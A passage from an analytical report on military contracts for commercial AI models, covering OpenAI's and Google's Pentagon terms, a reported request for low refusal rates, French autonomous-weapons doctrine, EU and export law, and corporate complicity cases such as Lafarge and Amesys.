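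Another clause bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act limits the use of the military to enforce the law inside the United States. The clause forbids only what the law already forbids, so its only added effect may be that the military also breaches the contract when it breaks the law.

### Whether cloud delivery prevents autonomous weapons

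OpenAI relies heavily on a technical safeguard. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices, and argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". If this were right, the gaps in the weapons clause would hardly matter.

But Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy by what the operator does, not by where the software runs. A model in a data centre could receive pictures from a drone, pick out a vehicle and send back an order to attack. If nobody had to approve the order, the weapon would be fully autonomous, even though the drone carried no OpenAI software.

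OpenAI's argument works better as a practical point, because it is hard to steer a drone from the cloud over a heavily jammed front. A drone that depends on a distant data centre becomes useless when jamming cuts its connection. Sending pictures back and forth may also take too long for a weapon chasing a moving target.

A model running in the cloud can choose buildings to bomb. It could compile the list over several hours and pass it to missiles that fly using simpler software from another company. Cloud delivery makes some fully autonomous weapons impractical, but not all, and it hardly affects the use of AI to select targets for humans to approve.

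### OpenAI's filters and staff

OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can run and update classifiers to check that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

The published extracts don't show which side would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. The Pentagon could point to its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI to its discretion over the filters. The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic would strengthen the Pentagon's position, because the judges held that training a model to decline certain tasks can make its supplier a supply chain risk. OpenAI's filters differ from training, but the Pentagon could make a similar argument about them.

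NSPM-11 may limit OpenAI's discretion as well. It calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from "disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval", as Small Wars Journal summarises it. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. The published accounts do not show whether the Pentagon has added such a term to OpenAI's contract. If it has, a stricter filter could count as degrading the system. OpenAI has also said it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but under such a term it might need federal approval to cut off a system that it accused the government of misusing.

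Like any filter, a classifier can't detect whether a list of vehicles in a satellite picture will serve a rescue mission or an air strike.

OpenAI's remaining safeguard is its staff; it says engineers with security clearances will work with the government and safety researchers will be "in the loop". But according to The Intercept, the contract documents describe the engineers' job as helping government employees install and use the system. They may do this in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Engineers there might well notice misuse, but nothing published gives them the authority to stop it, and their main task is to make the product useful.

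A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely before releasing the document. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI. But it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI secured more oversight.

### The request for fewer refusals

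One released document suggests that the Pentagon wanted less from the safety stack than OpenAI describes. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in this document the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that rarely declines a request. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the same contract amendment.

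OpenAI says the document was an early draft, and that it rejected the language and the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into the matter.

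A later version would settle this if the public could read it, but the government has redacted most of the text. OpenAI's denial is specific, and lying would be risky because a court might order the government to disclose the contract. The lawyer's first answer could also have been a mistake. The document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, whether or not OpenAI agreed.

The request is understandable, because commercial models sometimes refuse harmless questions about weapons, which would frustrate an army. But the word "minimal" does not distinguish those refusals from the ones that protect OpenAI's red lines, and a supplier that accepted it would struggle to justify refusing any lawful request.

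### Google's classified agreement

Google confirmed on 28 April 2026 that it had extended its Pentagon contract to classified work. An anonymous source told The Information, a technology news site, that the Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The reported terms come from that source alone, so they are less certain than the clauses OpenAI published.

Google's agreement reportedly also states that the Pentagon "should not" use the system to watch Americans en masse, run autonomous weapons or choose targets for them, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web calls this wording advisory. Lawyers who want to create a duty normally write "shall not" or "will not", as OpenAI's contract does.

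The sentence would be fairly strong if it were binding. It mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not, and it applies whether or not an existing rule requires human control. But like Directive 3000.09, it doesn't define "appropriate". The final phrase may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence would allow mass surveillance of Americans with proper human oversight.

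Two other reported terms make the sentence harder to enforce. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept control of its filters, so control over filters is the largest difference between the two deals. A request to adjust a filter may be quite reasonable, for example if it blocks a medic's questions about nerve gas, but the reported terms don't suggest that Google could refuse an unreasonable request.

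Google would also struggle to know how the Pentagon was using its AI. It provides its general models through a software interface on networks with no connection to the public internet, and according to The Next Web, it cannot see the requests or the answers. OpenAI's system also runs on classified networks, so the company presumably relies on its cleared staff for much of what it learns about the system's use.

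In practice, Google's position on general-purpose models is close to Mensch's, because it accepts that the government decides how to use them within the law. Google has put its reservations in writing, while Mistral has not published any for its military customers. But Google apparently has no more power than Mistral to act on such reservations.

### The drone contest and the employees' letter

On 11 February, Google told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. The software would have turned a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions. Google had advanced in the contest and officially withdrew for lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that it left after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports.

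Bloomberg published this on the day Google confirmed the classified deal. Google seems willing to sell general-purpose models for military use but unwilling to build at least some weapons technology itself. This limit needs no monitoring, unlike the wording in its contract.

Google's refusal, though, would slow the project down but probably not stop it. General language models are good at turning speech into instructions, and the Pentagon may use Gemini for any lawful purpose. If the Pentagon gave another company access, that company could build much of the swarm controller on top of Gemini. It would have to do so without Google's engineers, who won't adapt the model to the drones or fix it when it misunderstands an order.

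The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 of its employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. They feared the Pentagon could use the technology in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways" without their knowledge, according to the Miami Herald. They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding such harms only by rejecting every classified workload.

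The employees are right that Google can't check what happens on a network it can't see, and that a clause with "should not" gives it little to enforce. But most classified work is probably much more routine than they feared, and refusing all of it would also deny the military help with translation, logistics and network defence. A company that refused would give up many harmless uses to avoid a few harmful ones, without knowing how many there were of either.

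The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. About a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed an earlier letter, in May 2024, asking the company to end its military contracts.

Unlike the successful protest of 2018, this one failed within a day. Far fewer people signed the letter, and Google had much more to lose. Maven was worth a few million dollars, whereas by 2026 Google had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and provided Gemini to a workforce of three million. Google had also dropped the principles that employees could once have cited. The letter's organisers said they would keep campaigning until the company set "clear, enforceable lines".

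### The other suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection. Reflection, a start-up developing open models, had not yet released one. The Pentagon said it would put the technology to "lawful operational use". A Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts.

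One of the eight companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026). Their terms may therefore differ, even though all accept lawful use. A buyer with eight suppliers can also put more pressure on each. Warren cited reports that Pentagon officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give up its objections.

In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for all eight contracts. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a change to its terms since June. When The Intercept published its documents in September, OpenAI said that its signed agreement still ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making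 high-stakes automated decisions, but it did not repeat the conditions in the clauses.

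## What law applies when the supplier sets no limits of its own?

When a supplier sets no limits on military use, its customer must still obey the law of war and its own government's policy. Far fewer rules bind the supplier. EU and French laws on AI and corporate due diligence barely apply to Mistral's military sales, so the company's main legal constraints are export controls and the criminal law on complicity. France's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company can be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it knowingly helps the perpetrators, even if it doesn't share their aims.

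### The autonomous weapons that France rejects

France has opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2019, when the defence minister, Florence Parly, promised that "Terminator" would not parade on 14 July. But it defines such weapons narrowly. The definition comes from *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), an opinion by the defence ministry's ethics committee.

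The committee called these weapons SALA, from the French for "lethal autonomous weapon systems". A SALA can change its own operating rules beyond the limits people set at the start and decide to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. Few armies would want one, since a weapon that changes its own rules also endangers the side that owns it.

The committee accepted lethal systems that "integrate autonomy" but stay under human command, which it called SALIA. A commander may let a SALIA identify, classify, intercept and engage targets by itself, for a limited time, in a limited area and under set conditions. The system must also have safeguards that stop commanders from giving up their duty to assess and report on the situation.

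A SALIA may therefore attack without a human approving each attack. In a 2026 report for the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, the rapporteurs explain that the human has moved from "in the loop", authorising every use of force, to "on the loop". The operator sets the limits beforehand, supervises the weapon and can stop it.

French policy allows a weapon whose software chooses which targets to attack within an area that a commander has marked out, so the army could use one and still keep its promise about SALA. Anthropic's exclusion would have kept its models out of such a weapon. Leaving the rules to the ministry is therefore more permissive than Anthropic's terms were, even though France and Anthropic both say they reject "fully autonomous" weapons.

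Under the committee's conditions for SALIA, commanders must give each mission an objective, limits in space and time, and rules of engagement. They must explicitly approve any new framework for the weapon's use, no matter how urgent the situation. One SALIA may not send another on a mission beyond the original limits. The committee also recommended emergency deactivation where appropriate. A supplier would struggle to write rules this detailed and would find it even harder to enforce them.

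The committee argued that SALA would break the chain of command, offer no assurance of compliance with the law of war and offend against military ethics. It wanted France to refuse to use them and also to refuse to make or export them, which would affect suppliers. But the committee only advises the ministry, and the government's promise is a policy that a later government could change. France and about thirty other countries made a similar pledge at the Paris AI summit, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, but that pledge is not a treaty.

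Much of Mistral's known military work falls outside these categories. The committee excluded non-lethal systems that help people decide, so a language model that recommends targets to an officer is not a SALIA. In its January 2025 *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, which covers AI in general, the committee recommended that the ministry tie each system to defined uses for which it has been tested. That is hard to do for a general-purpose model that will attempt almost any task. The committee also recommended clearly defining the responsibilities of manufacturers, programmers, users and commanders. Mensch's division of labour, in which Mistral advises and the ministry decides, is a rough start on such a definition.

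French doctrine may well become more permissive. The Sénat rapporteurs want France to develop "ever more autonomous" systems for defence without adding many new rules, because they fear it will fall behind less scrupulous competitors. They would restrict how the army uses such systems but not what it may research. A supplier that follows the ministry's policy will follow any such change, much as OpenAI's clause on weapons depends on what Directive 3000.09 requires.

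### The legal review of new weapons

International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. These rules apply whether or not a weapon contains AI. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

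The ethics committee wrote in the 2025 opinion that an AI technology is not in itself a weapon, but that an army can use it in ways the law of war prohibits. A ministry therefore would not need a weapons review to buy a language model that summarises reports, but it would need one if its engineers later connected the same model to a system that identifies targets.

France reviews weapons during preparation, production and operational use, and again when a change to a weapon's functions could call the earlier legal opinion into question. This matters for AI because fine-tuning or an update can change what a model does in ways a soldier can't see. The committee wanted end-to-end reviews, especially where AI helps to identify or classify targets or to open fire. Mistral releases new models every few months, so reviewers would often have to decide whether a new version is different enough to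 need another review.

The state carries out the review, and Article 36 imposes no duty on the supplier. But reviewers can hardly assess a model without knowing how often and under what conditions it makes mistakes, and the supplier is usually the best source of that information. Mensch's "duty to advise" therefore has a practical role in the review, at least where a model goes into a weapon. States rarely publish their reviews, so a supplier that relies on them may never learn what the reviewers concluded.

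### Singapore and Luxembourg

Mistral's other two known military customers are Luxembourg and Singapore. Luxembourg shares France's position on SALA, according to the Sénat, and is a party to Additional Protocol I. Singapore is not a party to the protocol, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36.

Singapore has endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which recommends measures such as legal reviews. It also supported the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI. Both are voluntary, but the Geneva Conventions and the customary law of war bind Singapore's armed forces. Nothing suggests that the forces intend to break these laws. Still, if Mistral defers to each customer's rules, its models will operate under somewhat different limits in each country.

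### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and one is unlikely before 2028. States have discussed the subject since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In September 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of an international instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. That wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text was still secret when the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, announced the agreement.

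The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026) records that, in a July debate on the subject, a member of the governing party placed France with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, between about twenty states that wanted an immediate ban and the United States, which thought existing law was enough. France then pushed for more. On 22 October it and 49 other states called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian. The group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

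The decision fell to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on the 21st. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

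The experts may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, which makes the outcome a little better than another two years of general discussion. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a General Assembly committee approved in October.

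A protocol would bind states, which would then have to write any rules for companies into their own law. For now, Mistral cannot point to an internationally agreed line between permitted and forbidden autonomous weapons. France wants such a line, and a supplier could write one into its contracts without waiting for 128 governments to agree.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes safety duties on others, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that organisations sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private suppliers. In the 2025 opinion, the French ethics committee gave two reasons for it: the EU's member states keep sole responsibility for national security, and international law already governs war.

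The AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The French gendarmerie is part of the armed forces but also does ordinary police work. The Act would not apply if it used a Mistral model to support troops abroad, but would apply if it used the same model to investigate burglaries. A supplier that sells one product for both purposes has to comply with the Act for the civilian use.

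The Act still covers the underlying model, because it regulates general-purpose models separately and Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems". A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. If Mistral sells a model to banks, these duties still apply when it sells the same model to an army.

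The Act is unclear about a model that Mistral trains only for a ministry. A regulator could argue that the duties apply because the exclusion does not mention models. Mistral could reply that a model delivered to one ministry for secret work concerns national security, which the Act leaves to member states. A court would probably have some sympathy with Mistral's argument, since the EU would otherwise be inspecting the documentation of a French weapon.

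Even where the model duties apply, they would not restrict an army's choice of targets. The developer must include the model's acceptable use policies in its technical documentation, but the Act does not require a policy on warfare, so a supplier with very few rules can comply by recording them accurately.

### Why due diligence laws don't reach Mistral

Large companies have wider duties to look for harm connected with their business, but Mistral is too small to have them. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to companies that, counting subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide for two years in a row. Mistral has about 1,000 employees.

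The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive used to apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover, a threshold Mistral would soon have met. In early 2026, the EU raised it to more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros. Mistral's revenue target for 2026 is below the new turnover threshold, and companies don't have to comply until July 2029.

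Mistral's growth alone would not bring military use of its models under these laws. The French law requires a company to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses caused by its own activities or those of its subsidiaries, subcontractors and regular suppliers, but it does not list customers. Campaigners could argue that selling a model is one of Mistral's own activities, so the plan must cover what follows from the sale. They have used a similar argument against the bank BNP Paribas over its financing of oil and gas companies.

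After a sale, the EU directive covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, not the customer's use of it. It also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export, evidently because the EU wanted governments rather than companies to judge the risks of selling sensitive goods.

### Export controls

Export controls are the closest thing to a legal limit on whom Mistral may supply. Software specially designed or modified for military equipment generally counts as military goods, and a French company needs a licence to export it. EU rules require the French government to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the customer would use the goods in serious violations of the law of war. The government can also ask the customer to commit to a stated use and promise not to pass the goods on.

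A separate EU regulation covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It lists the items that need authorisation, and ordinary language models do not appear to be listed as a category. The government can still require a licence for an unlisted item in certain cases, for example if it might have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. A supplier that knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

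A standard Mistral model for office work in Singapore's defence ministry might therefore need no licence, while a version fine-tuned to operate a weapon probably would. Luxembourg is in the EU, so most dual-use goods can go there without authorisation, but military goods still need a transfer licence. Mensch did not tell the parliamentary inquiry which of Mistral's products need a licence.

These controls largely do not cover open-weight models. The EU's dual-use list exempts software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction, and a model under the Apache 2.0 licence appears to qualify. Mistral therefore needs the state's permission to send some specialised models even to a friendly army, but it can publish a general model without permission, although a hostile army could download it.

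A licence also reflects what the government knew when granting it. Officials can suspend or withdraw a licence if a customer starts committing crimes, but this does not delete software the customer already has. A company with a licence can still be prosecuted, since a court may look at what the company knew after the government approved the sale.

### Lafarge and the standard of knowledge

Under article 121-7 of the French criminal code, anyone who knowingly helps to prepare or commit a crime is an accomplice to it. Prosecutors can charge companies as well as individuals. The leading case on how much a company must know to be an accomplice concerns a cement factory.

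The *Decision* (2021) of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, describes how the French cement company Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria as armed groups took over the region. Lafarge owned the plant, near Jalabiya, through a local subsidiary. In 2012 it moved the foreign managers to Egypt but kept the Syrian staff working at the site. The subsidiary paid several armed factions, including Islamic State (IS), through intermediaries until IS seized the plant in September 2014.

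In 2018 investigating judges charged Lafarge with financing terrorism and with complicity in crimes against humanity. The Paris appeals court cancelled the complicity charge the following year. It reasoned that paying to keep the factory open did not show that Lafarge wanted to be associated with IS's crimes.

The Court of Cassation overturned this decision on 7 September 2021. It held that a person is an accomplice if they know that the perpetrators are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity and give help that makes those crimes easier. The accomplice need not belong to the criminal organisation, take part in its plan or approve of its crimes. Wanting to stay in business is a motive and does not excuse the help, so a supplier cannot defend itself by showing that it only wanted the revenue.

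But the ruling applies less clearly to a company that supplies armies. The judges referred to payments to an organisation "whose purpose is exclusively criminal", according to a statement quoted by Mines and Communities (2021). Money is useful for almost anything, so a company that gives millions to such an organisation can expect the money to fund crimes. An army mostly does lawful things, even if some of its units commit crimes, and a model that improves its supply of boots does not obviously help those units commit them.

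The ruling also came before any trial. The judges were deciding whether there was enough evidence to charge Lafarge, a much lower standard than conviction requires. The Court of Cassation upheld the complicity charge again in January 2024, but no court has yet tried Lafarge on it. The charge was still pending in April 2026, according to Entrevue's *Lafarge fait appel après sa condamnation pour financement du terrorisme en Syrie*.

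On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism. It fined the company 1.125 million euros, the maximum, and sentenced its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison, according to Batiweb's *Lafarge fait appel de sa condamnation pour financement du terrorisme*. Lafarge and its eight co-defendants have appealed, so the verdict is not final. El Baghouani (2026) reported in *Lafarge et les huit autres condamnés font appel de leurs peines* that no date for the appeal was public in late April.

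The trial court found that nearly 5.6 million euros had gone to armed groups, including a little over 500,000 to IS. In 2021, the Court of Cassation had relied on a much higher figure for IS, "several million dollars". The lower figure may help Lafarge argue that it contributed little to IS's crimes, although French law sets no minimum amount of help. The conviction itself has little relevance to Mistral, because financing terrorism is a separate offence that would not normally apply to supplying a state's army.

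### Amesys and Nexa

The case of Amesys, a French technology company, is closer to Mistral's situation because its customer was a government. Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's Libya an internet monitoring system called Eagle under a contract signed in 2007. After the regime fell in 2011, reporters found a surveillance centre in Tripoli with files on dissidents. Human rights groups filed a complaint, and Libyans told French investigators that officials had tortured them after reading their messages.

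Former Amesys managers founded Nexa Technologies and later sold a similar system to Egypt. In 2021 investigating judges charged both companies and several executives. The charge over Libya was complicity in torture, and the charges over Egypt also included complicity in enforced disappearances. In November 2022 the Paris appeals court upheld the charge against Amesys but cancelled those against Nexa and its executives. The Libyan case does not appear to have reached trial.

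Amesys argued that it signed the contract while Western governments, including France's, were repairing relations with Gaddafi. Official tolerance of the regime hardly shows that the company did not know how Gaddafi treated his opponents. Amesys had dealt with his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, whom a French court had convicted in his absence in 1999 over the bombing of a French airliner.

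The Libyan investigation suggests that a French company can face a complicity charge for selling a state a tool that has lawful uses. The outcome for Nexa suggests that investigators need more than a sale to a repressive government. Neither case has produced a judgment on how closely a product must be connected to particular crimes for its supplier to be complicit, and that question would probably decide a case about AI.

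### If a customer uses the model in unlawful attacks

Suppose a French supplier sells a model to a foreign army, which runs it on its own servers. The supplier's engineers fine-tune it to find possible targets in intelligence reports, then leave. The supplier cannot see how the army uses the model. A year later, credible reports accuse the army of deliberately bombing civilians.

Until the reports appear, the supplier is quite well protected if it doesn't see how the model is used. French law punishes an accomplice who helps knowingly, and carelessness is not enough. A prosecutor would have to prove more than that the supplier was unwise to sell to this army or might have guessed what the sale would lead to.

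Reports of an army's crimes can help show that a supplier knew about them, even if it can't see anything on the army's servers. A court can infer knowledge from the circumstances, including from crimes that are common knowledge. In the Lafarge case, the victims' lawyers pointed to the company's weekly security meetings on Syria and to four UN reports on the region, issued between July 2013 and August 2014. Lafarge's managers, who were running the factory from Egypt, could know that IS was carrying out executions without seeing one.

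The supplier could admit knowing about the attacks but deny knowing that its model had any part in them. Its lack of access helps it most here, because the army might be using the model for something else. But the supplier adapted this model to find targets, so the denial would be much less convincing than if it had sold a translation tool. A message from an engineer who recognised the model's output in a news report would weaken the denial further.

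A French company is criminally liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so an engineer's knowledge is not automatically attributed to the company. The prosecutor would look for evidence that the engineer's warning had reached someone with authority. Managers might try to avoid receiving such warnings, which would be risky because a written instruction not to ask would suggest that they suspected the answer.

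To be criminally liable, the supplier must also know about the crimes when it helps. Selling the model in good faith does not become a crime when the customer later misuses it. But every update, repair or round of fine-tuning is a new act of help, and by then the supplier may know far more than it did at the sale.

| What the supplier has learned | What it does next | Risk of complicity |
|---|---|---|
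| Nothing unusual | Delivers and fine-tunes the model | Very low |
| One newspaper reports unlawful attacks, without mentioning AI | Sends a routine update | Low, but rising if it asks no questions |
| A UN inquiry finds deliberate attacks on civilians, and reporters describe the model's part in them | Retrains the model for the same unit | High |
| The same | Ends all support, while the old copy keeps running | Low for later attacks |

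These ratings are estimates, since no French court has decided such a case about AI. The supplier's legal risk is probably highest when it first gives substantial help after receiving detailed, credible evidence of both the crimes and the model's part in them. That risk can arise before a court convicts the soldiers, but a single allegation on social media would not be enough to make a bug fix complicity in a war crime.

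The last row reflects the general rule that complicity requires an act of help before or during the crime. A supplier that stops helping is unlikely to become an accomplice to later attacks merely because it cannot delete the model.

The supplier also has a defence if there was no crime to assist. War crimes generally require intent, so if the model misidentified a school as a barracks and the officers honestly believed it, the attack may have been a terrible error but not a war crime. The supplier could then avoid a complicity charge because its product had failed, though it might face other claims over the failure.

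Not checking how customers use its AI therefore lowers a supplier's legal exposure at first, but much less once others have investigated and published their findings. It also puts an honest supplier at a disadvantage. A supplier that asks its customer for an explanation, records the answer and pauses risky work can later show that it took the reports seriously. A supplier with no procedure for asking would have to decide what to do in a hurry, probably while answering questions from a journalist.

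### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a higher standard for suppliers than French criminal law does. They are not binding, but they apply to companies of every size, including Mistral. They also cover relationships with state bodies, which would include a defence ministry.

Under the Principles, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm. They should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to their products through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it. A supplier in the hypothetical would therefore have to act on the reports even if a prosecutor could never prove that it had knowingly helped.

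The supplier's response should depend partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the customer's behaviour. It might ask for an investigation, or make further updates conditional on one. If it has too little leverage, it should look for ways to get more, for example by acting together with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account how severe the harm is and whether leaving would itself harm people. For instance, civilians might suffer if an army lost the software it uses to warn them about air raids.

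Under the Principles, companies should also check for risks before harm occurs and keep checking, more thoroughly where the possible harm is severe. This is hard to reconcile with Mensch's statement that Mistral claims no right to look into how the French forces use its products. The Principles treat a company's responsibility as separate from the state's, so Mistral would need some process of its own even if the ministry does its own checking through weapons reviews and lawyers. Mistral could ask the ministry for regular reports on what its models do, in as much detail as secrecy allows, without claiming a veto over any operation.

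## Should a company defer to a defence ministry on how its AI is used?

A defence ministry under an elected government has a strong claim to decide how its army fights. It doesn't follow that a company must supply AI for every purpose the ministry chooses. Mensch's argument for deference, put as premises and a conclusion, is roughly this:

1. A defence ministry answers to an elected government, and a company does not.
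2. Soldiers understand their work and its dangers better than a supplier does.
3. A supplier that limits how an army uses its product moves a public decision into private hands.
4. So a supplier should decide only whom to serve.

Mensch made the points about legitimacy and expertise to AFP and the parliamentary inquiry. He only implied that letting companies set limits would give them control over public decisions, but Pentagon officials and American defence executives have argued this at length.

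### The argument in Washington

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in February 2026 that Congress writes the laws on surveillance and the Pentagon obeys them. He said it was "not democratic" for one company to add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’* reports that later that month the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

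Palmer Luckey, who founded the American defence company Anduril, went further. He said a defence company that sets stricter limits than the law on whom it works with wants a "corporatocracy", with "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he sells to whomever the US government allows. By that standard, Mensch's freedom to choose customers already lets a private company interfere in foreign policy. Mensch can't easily use Luckey's argument, because refusing to sell to a ministry at all denies it more than ruling out two uses does.

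Luckey also made the practical argument in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that if every supplier set its own conditions, planners would have to check each operation against five companies' different rules. Anduril sells to the Pentagon and so has an interest in pleasing it, as Mistral does with the French ministry, but the difficulty Luckey describes is real.

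### Refusing a purpose and commanding soldiers

The premise about private hands equates declining to help with forbidding. A company that won't sell a model for autonomous weapons isn't giving orders to soldiers, and the ministry can still field the weapons with another company's model or its own. The ministry can also use the law to compel the supplier, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act, and courts and voters can then judge that decision.

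A supplier's refusal comes closer to a veto when it has no competitors. Anthropic was in that position until early 2026, because Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. By May eight companies had agreed to supply classified networks, and Anthropic had lost most of that power. Mistral has few French rivals, but the French defence ministry already runs other developers' open-weights models, so it could probably find a substitute for many tasks.

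Michael had a better complaint about how Anthropic's limits worked in practice. He gave the company hypothetical cases, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile that the US would have 90 seconds to shoot down, or a swarm of drones. Anthropic offered an exception for each. He objected that he "can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

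A supplier that grants exceptions case by case does gain a continuing say in military planning, which the argument from legitimacy is meant to prevent. A fixed limit avoids this problem if the supplier drafts it well. Anthropic, for example, could have exempted defences against missiles and drones from the start. Luckey's patchwork would also be less of a burden if suppliers used only a few limits with shared wording.

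A legislature can also claim to speak for voters. On the day Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) called his threats against Anthropic a "chilling abuse of government power". Congress had passed no law obliging AI companies to accept every lawful use, so Anthropic was not defying Congress when it declined two such uses.

Elected governments can also act unlawfully. DefenseScoop reports that some experts questioned the legality of the January raid that captured Maduro, and the Pentagon reportedly used Claude in it. Under an "any lawful use" term, the Pentagon first decides whether an operation is legal, and a court may never review that decision. A company's lawyers are not necessarily better judges, but it would be odd to require the company to assume that the ministry is always right.

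Even if the argument succeeds for France, Mistral needs a separate argument for each other customer. Luxembourg raises no obvious difficulty. Singapore holds regular elections, but the People's Action Party has governed it since 1959, so voters' power to remove a government is a weaker reason for deference there. Mensch has not explained why Mistral should defer to Singapore's ministry, although he may have good reasons, such as its record or its ties to France.

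### What developers know about their models

Soldiers know far more than a software company about ambushes, jamming and the enemy, but less about why a language model makes things up. Amodei relied on a developer's knowledge of its models when he argued, in his statement of 26 February 2026, against supplying Claude for fully autonomous weapons.

He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved. He said failures would endanger American troops and civilians, and that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that put them at risk. He also wrote that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that they needed guardrails "which don't exist today". The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on reliability.

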